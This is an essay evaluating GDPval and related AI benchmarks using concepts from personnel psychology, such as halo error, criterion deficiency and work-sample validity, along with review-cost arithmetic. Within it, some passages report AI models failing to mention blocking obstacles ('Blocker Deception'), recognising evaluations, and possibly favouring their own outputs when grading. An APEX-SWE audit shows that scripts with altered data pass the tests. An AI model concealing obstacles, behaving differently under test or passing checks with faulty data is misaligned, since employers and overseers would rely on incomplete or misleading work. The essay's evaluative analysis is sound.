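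A model that wins 39% of its comparisons could be better or worse than an ordinary member of the profession, depending on how the expert's document ranks among those that people in the occupation would have produced. Nobody has measured that rank. If the document is better than 80% of them, a randomly chosen colleague would beat it only 20% of the time (ignoring ties and grading errors), and the model would be doing better than an ordinary member of the profession. If the document is better than only 40% of them, a random colleague would win 60% of the time, and the same model would be well below the ordinary standard.

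The human deliverables may be better than average, because OpenAI accepted only about one applicant in ten and the expert who produced each deliverable had also written the task, so there was no risk of misunderstanding it. But some deliverables may be ordinary past work that the expert never expected to be compared with AI output. Patwardhan and colleagues noted that their estimate of how much time AI could save left out the possibility that the human deliverable was also undesirable.

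Using many tasks evens out the luck of getting an unusually good or bad document, but it doesn't correct for a pool of experts whose work is better or worse than the occupation's overall. That would take a human-against-human control, in which a second professional does each task from the same prompt and files, and graders compare the result with the original expert's document, just as they do with a model's. If second professionals won or tied 40% of the time, a model that also won or tied 40% of the time would be performing like a professional who gets the same instructions. The control would also show how often graders declare a tie between two human documents.

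GDPval has no such control, although it would be affordable. At the paper's average costs, one extra human deliverable for each of the 220 public tasks would cost about $79,000, and grading each one three times would cost another $57,000. These estimates use median wages, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that experienced experts probably cost more. OpenAI would have to pay for the deliverables only once, and every later model's score would be easier to interpret.

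Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that they could eventually replace the human documents with the work of increasingly strong models. They present this as an advantage because the benchmark would never saturate. But the scores would no longer compare models with professionals, and would have the same limits as GDPval-AA's ratings.

### Halo and contamination

Graders may prefer a document partly for reasons that have little to do with how well it serves its purpose. **Halo error** occurs when a rater's general impression, or one conspicuous quality, influences the rating of everything else. A manager who admires the way an employee speaks in meetings may also overrate the employee's bookkeeping. Psychologists use the term **criterion contamination** when something other than job performance affects a measure of job performance. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* cites studies in which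 employees' height, facial attractiveness and ethnicity influenced their supervisors' ratings.

An inappropriate performance measure can be unfair to individuals, and it can also make hiring less effective. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) warns that a selection test can predict such a measure well and still do an organization little good. If a company's ratings favor tall people, hiring applicants who resemble its highest-rated staff may make its workforce taller without improving the work.

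According to *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, researchers have often suggested replacing supervisors' ratings with production records, sales quotas or work-sample tests, because of rating errors such as halo and leniency. This makes sense for a work sample like Campion's test for mechanics, which he divided into steps. GDPval is also a work sample, but its graders give an overall verdict, so its grading can have the same weaknesses as supervisors' ratings.

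*Gender equity in hiring* cites evidence that halo doesn't necessarily make ratings less accurate. An employee who is careful about one thing is often careful about others, so a general impression can contain real information. A manager may have learned from experience that analysts who line up their columns also check their sums.

That experience may mislead graders when they judge AI work. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance and GPT-5 did best on accuracy, including calculations. If good layout and correct numbers come from different models, a grader who infers one from the other will make more mistakes than with human work.

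### What graders say and what moves them

Patwardhan and colleagues automatically sorted the graders' written justifications, assigning at most one reason to each comparison. In the 2025 version of the paper, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they didn't follow instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to provide a promised file or ignored the reference data.

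The 2026 version no longer lists Claude among the models that lost mainly for that reason, and says that both Claude and GPT-5 were better at following instructions. It also changes its description of GPT-5's particular strength from accuracy to following instructions. The categories overlap, because a file in the wrong format is both a formatting problem and a failure to follow instructions. Such a classification can show that formatting mattered a lot for GPT-5, but it can't measure how much.

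Written reasons also have a limitation that better sorting can't fix. A grader impressed by a report's appearance may sincerely write that it is "more thorough", so a halo effect, if there is one, will look like a judgment about substance.

Results by file type also suggest that Claude's layouts may have swayed the graders. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude had a win rate of 14% on plain text, compared with 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint presentations. But Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work, so the gap may have little to do with layout.

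The best evidence from GDPval itself is an experiment in which a longer prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. The prompt included instructions to avoid emojis and unusual characters, use common fonts, and make most charts at least half as wide as the page. It also listed five mandatory checks. Three were about appearance, one was about matching the deliverable to the instructions, and one was about submitting the right files in working order.

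The black squares, which had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Better formatting may not explain all of the increase in the win rate, because the prompt also asked for correct and concise work, and OpenAI made other changes at the same time. But most of the PowerPoint files still had egregious errors, so fixing all the formatting might raise the win rate by more than five points.

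*Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022), from Cambridge University Press & Assessment, describes an experiment designed to isolate the effect of appearance, using 40 scripts from a school physical education exam marked out of 60. Volunteers copied the scripts by hand and made second versions that differed in one respect: neater pages, clearer handwriting, better spelling and grammar, or blanks in place of wrong answers. None of the changes should have earned extra marks. Ten experienced examiners, who didn't know about the changes, ranked the scripts in packs of four, and each examiner saw only one version of any script.

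| Change to the script | Average effect on its position, in marks out of 60 | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Neater pages | +1 | 0.78 |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | +1 | 0.44 |
| Clearer handwriting | +5 | 0.054 |
| Blanks instead of wrong answers | −5 | 0.03 |

The handwriting effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of it may be reasonable, since an examiner can't give credit for an answer that nobody can read. But one examiner said that "the writing is lovely, which does help a marker", and another admitted that neat writing can make examiners more favorable toward a script. The result for neatness does not rule out an effect, because there were only ten scripts for each feature and the 95% range runs from about six marks worse to eight marks better.

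The result for blanks may be the most relevant to AI. Blanks and wrong answers both earn zero under the marking scheme, but the examiners ranked scripts with blanks lower. At work, a wrong figure is often worse than a missing one, because somebody may act on it. If GDPval's graders react as these examiners did, they will favor a model that fills in every section over one that leaves blank the parts it can't answer. In its longer prompt, OpenAI told GPT-5 to come as close as possible to a complete solution, but also to mention anything it couldn't do.

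Length might also sway graders. Benton and Gallacher checked whether examiners who compared essays used length as a shortcut. Very short essays did badly, but very long ones did no better than essays of average length. The pattern was the same when the principal examiner marked the essays in the ordinary way, so in that exam comparing didn't make examiners more susceptible to length than marking did. OpenAI could run the same check on GDPval by comparing the verdicts with word counts. The result might well be different, because the essays averaged 500 words, and a grader who has to read two long reports has more reason to look for shortcuts.

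### Whether formatting is part of the work

Graders have good reason to care about appearance. The Hawaiian golf club asked for a procedure that was "easy to follow, professionally branded", and suitable for printing, so a concierge who hands in an ugly document has not done the whole task. Black squares in a contract are a defect, and a slide with text running off the edge can lose a sale. Patwardhan and colleagues list structure, style, format and aesthetics, alongside correctness, among what expert graders consider. From this point of view, the five points that GPT-5 gained from the longer prompt were a real improvement in its work.

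The graders are also experts, who can judge substance as well as presentation. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* cites a 2021 study in which Davies and colleagues had mathematicians and educated non-mathematicians compare written explanations of mathematical proof. The two groups' scores were only modestly correlated, and the non-mathematicians did not produce a reliable ranking. If good prose had been enough to win, both groups should have been able to recognize it.

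A grader's overall preference between two deliverables doesn't show how much weight the grader gave to each flaw. A colleague can fix a bad layout in minutes without knowing much about the subject, but a mistaken assumption in a financial model may require an expert to rebuild the model. The grader sees the bad layout immediately but may not find the mistaken assumption in an hour. A grader in a hurry will tend to give more weight to whatever is easier to see.

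I would put the boundary at the point where appearance affects the verdict on substance.

Graders are supposed to prefer a well-designed procedure to a cluttered one, but they commit halo error if they believe its steps are more accurate because the page looks good. OpenAI could distinguish the effects of content and presentation by asking graders for a separate verdict on each, or by giving them the same content in two layouts, as the Cambridge researchers did with handwriting. Until then, a higher win rate may reflect better analysis, better slides or both.

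### Recognizable authors

GDPval's graders could sometimes recognize AI work by its style, even though the files didn't name the model. GPT-5's black squares were probably an even clearer sign than Claude's use of the first person. This makes the prompt experiment harder to interpret, because removing the squares both improved the documents and made them harder to identify as AI work.

Graders who think they recognize the AI's document could be biased for or against it. Those who fear for their profession may mark it down, while AI enthusiasts may forgive its faults. OpenAI could test for this by asking graders, after each verdict, which document they thought a machine had made. If the model's win rate were similar whether they guessed right or wrong, recognition would be a minor concern. Rewriting all the documents in a uniform style would better hide who made them, but would also remove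 differences in writing and layout that a client would care about.

An AI model used as a grader may recognize and favor its own work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their automated grader agreed less with experts when grading OpenAI's stronger models. They link this to a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, "LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations".

Lower agreement is only indirect evidence of favoritism, since a grader that was too harsh on models from its own family would also disagree with the experts. Human graders also agree less with each other about capable models, although the automated grader came closest to human levels of agreement on models from other companies. Comparing win rates would be a more direct test. It would be good evidence of self-preference if the automated grader gave OpenAI's models higher win rates than the human experts did but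 gave Claude about the same rate. OpenAI already has both sets of verdicts for the same deliverables, so it could run this test without new grading.

### How bad the losses were

GDPval came close to measuring absolute quality when it had other experts review a subset of GPT-5's losses. They rated a deliverable "acceptable but subpar" if someone could still use it, and "bad" if it was unfit for use, for example because it was incoherent or irrelevant.

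GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If the reviewed losses were typical, its deliverables as a whole break down roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Share of reviewed losses | Share of all deliverables |
|---|---|---|
| Won or tied in the original comparison | | 39% |
| Lost, but the second expert preferred GPT-5's work | 23% | 14% |
| Lost, acceptable but subpar | 48% | 29% |
| Lost, bad | 26% | 16% |
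| Lost, catastrophic | 3% | 2% |

GPT-5's win-or-tie rate was 39%, but up to 82% of its deliverables may have been usable. For an employer who needs adequate work quickly, the win-or-tie rate greatly understates how well GPT-5 did. The 82% is probably too high, though, because nobody checked whether the deliverables that won or tied were usable. Some may have beaten a weak human document and still been unfit for use. The experts could also prefer GPT-5's work to the human's, so their judgments were partly comparative. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to an absolute measure because it scores work by whether a client would accept it.

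The win-or-tie rate counts every loss the same, so it doesn't show which losing deliverables were still usable and which were catastrophic. For GPT-5, the few catastrophic deliverables may matter more than all the bad ones. There were almost nine bad deliverables for every catastrophic one, and an expert's time to redo a task costs $361 on average. The catastrophic deliverables would therefore cost more in total than redoing the bad ones if each cost more than about $3,100, and a wrong diagnosis could easily cost more than that.

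A rising win rate doesn't show that these failures are becoming rarer. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons. If 3% of those losses were catastrophic, as with GPT-5, that would be about one deliverable in 220. But if the improvement came mostly from better layout and fuller detail, GPT-5.5 might still fail catastrophically about once in 55 tasks, as GPT-5 did. Catastrophes would make up about 12% of its losses, and its score would still be 84.9%.

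## Parts of job performance that a deliverable does not show

A GDPval grader sees a request, the reference files and two finished documents. An employer who gives an accountant the same assignment also finds out whether she asked about a figure that looked wrong, reported a missing file, and fixed the report after the client objected. Better graders would not add these behaviors to the score, because finished documents rarely show them.

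### What performance includes

**Criterion deficiency** is the part of job performance that a measure leaves out. A call center that rates its staff only by calls per hour has a deficient measure, because it leaves out whether callers got an answer. The term strictly applies to criteria, and a benchmark is closer to a predictor, but people use a benchmark as a criterion when they treat its score as job performance itself. TechRepublic did this when it called GDPval a "flagship test for occupational performance".

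Psychologists need a list of what job performance includes before they can tell what a measure leaves out. They usually start with Borman and Motowidlo's *Expanding the Criterion Domain to Include Elements of Contextual Performance* (1993), which separates task performance from contextual performance. **Task performance** is the work that produces an organization's goods and services or directly supports their production. **Contextual performance** maintains the social and organizational setting for that work. It includes volunteering for extra duties, persisting when a task gets difficult, helping colleagues, following rules even when they are inconvenient, and supporting the organization's aims. Other researchers call much the same behavior organizational citizenship. A third component, **counterproductive behavior**, harms the organization or the people in it, for example through theft,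 absence or disregard for safety rules.

In *Evidence That Task Performance Should Be Distinguished From Contextual Performance* (1994), Motowidlo and Van Scotter studied 421 US Air Force mechanics and found that task performance and contextual performance contributed independently to supervisors' ratings of overall performance. A mechanic who was good at repairs could still get a mediocre rating if he didn't help others.

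Rotundo and Sackett (2002) compared all three components in *The Relative Importance of Task, Citizenship, and Counterproductive Performance to Global Ratings of Job Performance*. Managers read profiles of fictional employees who differed on the components and gave each employee an overall rating. The researchers used the ratings to work out how much weight each manager gave to each component. One group of managers gave the most weight to task performance, another gave the most to counterproductive behavior, and a third gave large and roughly equal weights to both, so citizenship did not come first in any group.

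A GDPval score measures only the part of task performance that ends up in a file. For managers in the second group, even a perfect score would leave out what they care about most. The low weight on citizenship makes leaving out contextual performance look less serious, and some of that component, such as defending the company's reputation, hardly applies to software. But if an AI system takes over half of a department's documents, the remaining staff still have to train newcomers and cover for sick colleagues, with fewer people to do it.

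Measuring task performance alone can be defended. *The Relationships Between Traditional Selection Assessments and Workplace Performance Criteria Specificity* (Rojon, McDowall and Saunders, 2015) cites a 2005 analysis by Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones, who found that people who do well on one dimension of performance usually do well on the others, and that the dimensions share about 60% of their variance. An employer who knows only that someone does good work can therefore guess that they are probably reliable in other ways.

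Rojon and colleagues combined 67 studies with 48,209 participants and found a reason to measure the dimensions separately. Tests of ability and personality predicted performance substantially better when researchers measured a specific dimension than when they used a single overall rating. The 60% also comes from ratings of people. AI systems that write better reports are not necessarily better at admitting problems, and recent test results from OpenAI, described below, suggest that one kind of good conduct can improve while another gets worse.

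### Best work and ordinary work

Measures of task performance can also differ in whether they capture what someone can do or usually does. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) made this distinction in *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance*, a study of supermarket cashiers. Electronic checkout records showed how fast and accurately the cashiers worked on ordinary days. The researchers also had the cashiers ring up a standard set of groceries as quickly as they could without making mistakes.

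Cashiers' ordinary speed was only weakly correlated with their top speed, both among new hires and among those who had been in the job longer. If the correlation were 0.3, a cashier in the faster half on the test would have only about a 60% chance of being in the faster half on an ordinary day, compared with 50% by chance. The usual explanation is that a test of top speed mostly reflects ability, while ordinary speed also depends on how hard people choose to work when nobody is timing them.

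Sackett and his colleagues listed three conditions for a measure of **maximum performance**: people know they are being evaluated, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the test is short enough for them to keep up the effort. **Typical performance** is what people do over long periods without such instructions. Most work-sample tests measure something close to maximum performance, and so does GDPval, which gives each model one well-defined task at a time with everything it needs.

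In the experiment that raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points, Patwardhan and colleagues even wrote the second condition into the prompt, telling the model to take its time, be thorough, and treat every formatting error as a major issue. An employee who wants a report before lunch is more likely to type two lines and choose a faster, cheaper setting. The resulting document reflects the system's typical performance in that office, and it may be a good deal worse than the benchmark version.

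Current models may meet the first condition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from November 2026, showed more signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. He expects later models in the series to recognize tests every time unless OpenAI changes course. This does not show that the models produce better documents for GDPval than for customers. The risk that models perform better when tested is probably greater in tests of conduct, where the desired answer is easier to guess. Comparing a model's benchmark work with its work on similar requests from real users would settle the question.

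The human deliverables in GDPval that come from an expert's past work are samples of typical performance, unlike those that experts wrote for the benchmark. The more of them come from past work, the more GDPval compares a model's best work with a professional's ordinary work. That comparison is a reasonable one for an employer to make, but the result would change if the professionals had also known that someone would grade their work against a machine's.

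### Asking, reporting and revising

A large part of professional work happens before a document is written or after someone reads it. GDPval leaves this out by design, since the model cannot ask questions beforehand or get a response from the client afterwards. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts, they therefore could not see whether GPT-5 would have asked for the missing information.

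Test designers could check whether a system asks for missing information by removing a necessary fact from the request, giving the system a colleague who knows it, and recording whether the system asks before it starts to write. They would also have to count unnecessary questions, since an assistant who checks every detail with the boss saves the boss no time. To test revision, they could send back the grader's comments and see whether the second version fixes the problems without damaging the rest. Follow-through takes longer to test. If a system promises to update a forecast when the March figures arrive, someone has to supply the figures in March and check whether it does. Selection psychologists already use role-plays to test this kind of conduct, such as an exercise with an angry customer.

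In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions, waits for a person's input on consequential decisions, and adapts when requirements change. These are the company's claims about its own product, and a win-or-tie rate could not confirm or refute them.

Tests of counterproductive behavior are more developed. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on an internal benchmark of difficult business situations in which a model with access to a company's computers might expose confidential information, share a dashboard too widely or delete data. Unintended outcomes were 89% less frequent with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 74.7% less frequent than with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These are large improvements, but the figures are relative, so they don't show how often Astra still goes wrong. If Sol went wrong in half of the situations, Astra did so in about one in 18, but if Sol went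 wrong in only one in 50, Astra did so in about one in 450. An employer deciding whether to give Astra access to customer records needs to know the absolute rate.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that both models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section called "Blocker Deception".

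Suppose a company asks a model to add up the monthly sales of twelve branches, and one branch's file won't open. The model could stop and explain the problem, or it could add up the other eleven and hand in a tidy report without mentioning the missing branch. The total in that report would be wrong, and a reader who didn't count the rows wouldn't notice. An employer would fault an accountant who did this regularly, even if her reports looked good.

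These two results point in opposite directions for the same models. Improper actions are counterproductive behavior, while failing to mention a missing file shows a lack of conscientiousness and candor, and could also count as counterproductive if deliberate. An employer who saw only the improvement in improper actions would have overestimated the models' candor about missing files. OpenAI's document benchmarks would not have revealed this problem either, and might favor a model that does not mention the missing file. Graders who dislike blanks more than wrong answers, as the examiners in the Cambridge experiment did, would prefer a sales report that looks complete to one with an acknowledged gap.

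According to OpenAI, instructions that it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. An employer may therefore get different behavior from the same model in different products, so a test of candor has to specify the instructions as well as the model. The prompt that Patwardhan and colleagues wrote for GPT-5 already told it to mention any part of a task it could not solve and to end its answer with its confidence in the submission, from 0 to 100. Graders' verdicts would be a good check on these numbers, because a model that reports 95% confidence in bad work does not help the person who has to find the errors.

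### What a benchmark owes its own claims

No test covers everything, so a list of missing behavior is not in itself a criticism. Hua and colleagues propose a way to decide which omissions count against a benchmark. They ask its designers to record four things, and the grants manager's task from GDPval shows what the record looks like:

| Field | Question | The grants manager's task |
|---|---|---|
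| Represented activity | What kind of work is this? | Design |
| Tested setting | Under what conditions does the system work? | It acts as a federal grants manager, with no reference documents; the request names the federal rules |
| Required work product | What must the work leave for the next person or system? | A risk assessment tool for grant reviews |
| Evaluated result | What does the score check? | Experts compare whole documents; the scoring guide covers formatting, headings, length, topics and citations |

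The first three fields come from research on how people work. Abbott argued in his study of professions that the same problem can belong to different occupations, each with its own standards. Suchman observed that people follow plans loosely and rely on the materials and circumstances at hand, so a change of setting changes the work. The third field comes from research on coordination, because one person's output is usually another person's input. For example, a reviewer who has to verify a figure can't use it without a source, even if it is accurate. The fourth field, from Messick and Kane, separates what the worker must produce from the part of it that somebody checks.

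Hua and colleagues then compare the last two fields. If the score does not cover a requirement, they ask where that requirement came from. The omission is an **evaluation gap** if the requirement is in the task itself, including the instructions and the model answer, or follows from what the benchmark's designers claim to measure. The designers should then either add a check or narrow their claim. If the requirement has neither source, and an analyst inferred it from how such work normally proceeds, the omission is a **scope boundary**. The score remains valid for the designers' own claim, but nobody should use it to support a broader one.

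In the grants manager's task, approving and filing the tool lie beyond the scope boundary, because they appear in neither GDPval's instructions nor its designers' claims. The instructions do require the tool to work for every type of applicant and to include a yes-or-no question for each topic except conflicts of interest, but the scoring guide doesn't check the first requirement or the exception. These evaluation gaps make a score based on the guide weaker evidence than a comparison by experts, who could at least notice if a tool failed on either point.

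One question in OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark about old US Treasury bulletins, asks for an inflation-adjusted comparison of defense spending, using monthly figures from two bulletins and a price index that the system has to find itself. The score depends only on the final number. A model that had memorized the answer in training would get full credit, although the benchmark is intended to test reasoning grounded in the documents. An analyst who gave a manager only that number would probably have to explain where it came from.

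The most detailed evidence concerns APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. In one task, an AI system has to write a script that uploads a list of users to a dated folder in a simulation of Amazon's cloud storage. Six automatic tests check that the script runs and leaves a non-empty file, in the correct format, in the right place. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five dummy users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. When the researchers added a single check comparing the uploaded rows with the original list, all three failed and the benchmark's own solution still passed.

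They then read the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type, in which a system has to connect different business services:

| How much of the source data the tests check | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All of it | 12 |
| Some of it | 10 |
| None of it | 3 |

In 13 of the 25 tasks, a deliverable could contain altered data and still pass. One of these tasks asks for an archive of customer support tickets. A script passed all 14 tests without ever looking at the tickets. It uploaded a table with headings but no rows and reported that it had archived nothing. Eleven of the 13 tasks produced several records, while 10 of the 12 fully checked tasks produced a single record or value. A test that looks for one ticket number is much easier to write than one that verifies a thousand rows.

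The audit has limits. The researchers judged the 13 tasks from the test code and confirmed the problem by running scripts in only two. Two coders working separately agreed on 21 of the 25 tasks (kappa = 0.73). A third coder later agreed on all 25, but by then the team had used these same tasks to clarify its definitions. More importantly, people wrote the faulty scripts, so the audit shows that an AI system could pass with wrong data but not how often any system has. It therefore gives no corrected score for APEX-SWE.

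Altered data also differs from most of the omissions in this section because it is visible in the deliverable, so better tests could catch it without changing the task. However much grading improved, graders could not tell from a finished grants tool whether its author would have reported a missing file.

In GDPval's defense, a benchmark is not at fault for leaving out what it never claimed to measure. A typing test can measure typing well without measuring how typists treat customers. GDPval states its exclusions openly, and by the definitions that Hua and colleagues use, they do not make the score invalid.

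But the reply applies only to the claim the designers made. Since an evaluation gap depends on what people claim, the same omission can move from one category to the other even if the test doesn't change. If a company sold a model as a competent grants manager and cited GDPval as proof, the claim would cover approval records and conversations with applicants, and their absence from the test would be a gap. OpenAI introduced the GPT-6.2 models as "A new standard for professional work" and wrote of "Professional outputs that match industry standards". A benchmark of documents can support the second phrase much better than the first.

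### Who answers for the work

When an accountant gets a tax return wrong, her client expects her to answer for it, which includes admitting the mistake, explaining how it happened and correcting it. AI developers can test whether a model does the same by showing it an error in its earlier work and recording whether it admits the error, invents an excuse or changes something that was right.

The other part is accountability, which depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake. If the accountant gets a tax return wrong, she may lose the client, her job or her license, and her firm may have to pay damages. An AI system has no license or salary to lose, so the loss from its mistake falls on the client, the employee who sent the return, the employer or the company that supplied the system. Laws and contracts determine how they share it. A model could pass every test of honesty about its mistakes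 without changing who bears the loss, so no benchmark score can show that a system is accountable.

Human employees rarely bear the full cost of their mistakes, so an AI's inability to do so is a weaker objection to using it than it may seem. A junior analyst who loses millions of a client's money cannot repay it, and the employer usually has to deal with the claim. For an AI's mistakes, the supplier could accept liability in a contract, or the employer could buy insurance. Accountability also helps make people careful, but where care is the concern, developers can test for it directly by counting errors.

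Still, someone has to approve the work. In the grants office, it might be a manager who has never seen the AI system and whose name goes on the file. That manager has good reason to read the document closely, especially if the system tends not to mention missing information. This review adds to the time it takes to use AI, but a win-or-tie rate does not include that time.

### The cost of checking

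Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) measured review time at 109 minutes per deliverable. GPT-5 alone is 90 times faster than an expert. If an expert reviews each deliverable and redoes the ones that aren't good enough, the average task takes 360 minutes instead of 404, which is 1.12 times faster. The financial saving also shrinks. An expert's own work costs $361 per task and a review costs $86, so GPT-5 goes from being 474 times cheaper to 1.18 times cheaper once review and rework are included.

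The same formula gives the point at which using a model begins to pay. Every attempt takes 113.5 minutes (about four and a half for GPT-5 to do the task and 109 for the review), and each one that succeeds saves the expert 404 minutes, so the success rate has to be at least

113.5 / 404 ≈ 28%

At 29.1%, OpenAI's o4-mini was barely worth the trouble.

An expert could also ask the model to try again after a failure. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the average time with GPT-5 falls to 113.5 / 0.39, or 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as working alone. Someone who kept retrying with GPT-4o until it succeeded would take more than twice as long as working alone. The assumption of equal chances could be wrong in either direction. A model that doesn't understand a task may fail it every time. But experts can improve their instructions after each failure and get faster at reviewing,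 so Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula understates the time the models save.

Several other assumptions matter more than the choice between one attempt and many. The table shows how the result changes if one of them changes and everything else stays the same:

| Assumption | Average minutes per task | Speed compared with an unaided expert |
|---|---|---|
| As published for GPT-5 | 360 | 1.12 |
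| Only clear wins are acceptable (35.5%) | 374 | 1.08 |
| The expert spends 30 minutes writing the request | 390 | 1.04 |
| Reviews take twice as long | 469 | 0.86 |
| The expert can repair a failed deliverable in half the usual time | 237 | 1.7 |
| 82% of deliverables are usable | 186 | 2.2 |
| The model succeeds 84.9% of the time, like GPT-5.5 | 175 | 2.3 |
| Every deliverable is acceptable | 114 | 3.6 |

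The second row is there because the paper is inconsistent about ties. It defines the win rate as the share of deliverables that graders rated better than the human expert's, but its 39% for GPT-5 matches OpenAI's later figure for wins and ties combined. Including ties seems right for this purpose, since an employer would accept a document as good as the expert's.

The time needed to write the request is a more serious omission. GDPval's task writers supplied the context, and the calculation excludes their time. If an employee needs more than 44 minutes to gather the files and explain the job, GPT-5's advantage disappears. Employees also have to explain a task when they delegate it to a colleague, but not when they do it themselves.

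The review time is uncertain too. The 109 minutes come from graders who compared the model's document with a human expert's. An employee who reviews a real deliverable reads only one document, which could save time, but errors are harder to spot without a good version for comparison. Someone who is legally responsible for a brief or a diagnosis may check every source and take much longer than a grader. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer always makes the right decision, although GDPval's own experts disagreed in almost three cases out of ten.

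The largest corrections in the model's favor concern deliverables that lose to an expert's. These are often still usable, as the second opinions on GPT-5's losses showed, and a flawed draft can be quicker to fix than to replace. Patwardhan and colleagues also count no time for checking human work, though most offices check it. If every human deliverable needed the same 109-minute review, GPT-5's advantage would rise from 1.12 to about 1.20.

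The published result multiplies the average failure rate by the average task length, which assumes that models fail equally often on short and long tasks. They failed more often on long ones, which take the longest to redo. Suppose half the tasks took an expert 100 minutes and half took 708, so that the average was still 404. If GPT-5 succeeded on 58% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones, its average success rate would still be 39%, but the expert would need an average of 418 minutes per task with its help, slightly more than without it. OpenAI could replace this invented example with a real calculation, because it has the success rate and completion time for every task.

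All the measured times date from 2025 and come from models that OpenAI has since replaced. At GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9%, the formula implies that an expert would work about 2.3 times as fast, provided that the model's documents take no longer to produce or review. If reviews take twice as long because the documents are longer or their errors are harder to find, the expert would work only about 1.4 times as fast. At 109 minutes per review, even a model that never failed would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast.

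An employer who wants to go much faster has to check less. Reviewing one in five of GPT-5's deliverables and accepting the rest unread would cut the average time per task to about 76 minutes, more than five times as fast as an unaided expert. But judging by the second opinions on GPT-5's losses, roughly 18% of its deliverables were unfit for use. In every 100 tasks, the employer would accept about 14 of these unread, including one or two that the experts would have called catastrophic.

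## How well work samples predict job performance, and whether that carries over to AI

An employer who accepts an AI system's documents unread trusts that a good test score predicts good work. For human applicants, the best current estimate of the correlation between work-sample test scores and job performance (the validity coefficient) is 0.33, down from the long-accepted figure of 0.54.

### How 0.54 became 0.33

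The higher number comes from a 1984 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Hunter and Hunter. It put work samples slightly ahead of cognitive ability tests, which had 0.51. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) expanded and updated that article and became the standard reference, with more than 6,500 citations by 2023.

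Other summaries gave lower figures. In 1984 Schmitt and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.32 across seven studies with fewer than 400 people in total, and Russell and Dean later found 0.37 for studies from 1984 to 1992. These are raw correlations, which psychologists usually adjust upward, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. It was still hard to resolve, because Hunter and Hunter had left no record of which studies they used.

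In *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005) found serious problems in the older literature. An influential 1974 review by Asher and Sciarrino had counted written tests of job knowledge as work samples. Some of its correlations also came from studies that compared only the highest and lowest thirds of people. Leaving out the middle third inflates a correlation, for example from 0.26 to about 0.31 if scores are normally distributed.

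In other studies, the person who judged employees' performance had also given them the work-sample test or knew their scores. A supervisor who saw a mechanic rebuild a gearbox perfectly in the test may remember it at the next appraisal, a problem called criterion contamination. Roth and colleagues found six such correlations, averaging 0.69. After they excluded the unsuitable studies, the average was 0.26, or 0.33 when corrected for unreliable measures of performance.

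The lower figure was fairly stable across kinds of study. It differed little between studies using supervisors' ratings and those using objective records, or between studies of soldiers and of civilians, and it showed no clear trend from simple jobs to complex ones. Studies published after 1982 had a somewhat lower average than older ones (0.25 against 0.31 before correction). But only one of the correlations came from job applicants. The rest came from people who already had the job, which matters for a dispute described below.

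Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the evidence for many selection methods in 2022 and explained the practical consequences a year later. They also give 0.33 for work samples, but they worked from existing meta-analyses, so this is not an independent confirmation. According to a summary published by SIOP, structured interviews (0.42), job knowledge tests (0.40) and empirically keyed biodata (0.38) did better. Empirically keyed biodata are questions about an applicant's background, scored by how well the answers have predicted performance in the past. Cognitive ability tests came fifth, at 0.31.

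Four of these five methods are specific to the job, which supports the old argument for samples over signs. An interview, in which applicants only talk about work, predicts performance better than a test in which they do some, possibly because interviewers can ask about many qualities, including ones that a short exercise would never bring out.

Validity also varies widely around these averages. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues estimate that the middle 80% of validity coefficients run from 0.18 to 0.66, depending on things like the quality of the interview and the measure of performance. A particular work-sample test could likewise predict performance much better or worse than the average of 0.33 suggests. Murphy, in *Interpreting validity evidence* (2023), thinks researchers should stop treating selection methods as competitors, because employers rarely use only one. Sackett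 and colleagues estimate that six common methods combined have a validity of 0.61.

### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Supervisors disagree about the same employee, and no test can closely predict a rating that depends partly on who gives it. Psychologists therefore estimate what the correlation would be if the criterion contained no measurement error:

corrected validity = observed validity / √(reliability of the criterion)

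The two averages that Roth and colleagues report, 0.26 and 0.33, imply a reliability of about 0.62:

0.26 / √0.62 ≈ 0.33

They rightly don't correct for measurement error in the test itself, because an employer has to make decisions with the test as it is.

The corrected validity depends on which reliability estimate researchers use for supervisors' ratings. It would be 0.36 with the older estimate of 0.52 and 0.32 with the newer average of 0.65. Sackett and colleagues warn against the common mistake of treating a low reliability estimate as the cautious choice, because it produces a larger correction and makes the test look better.

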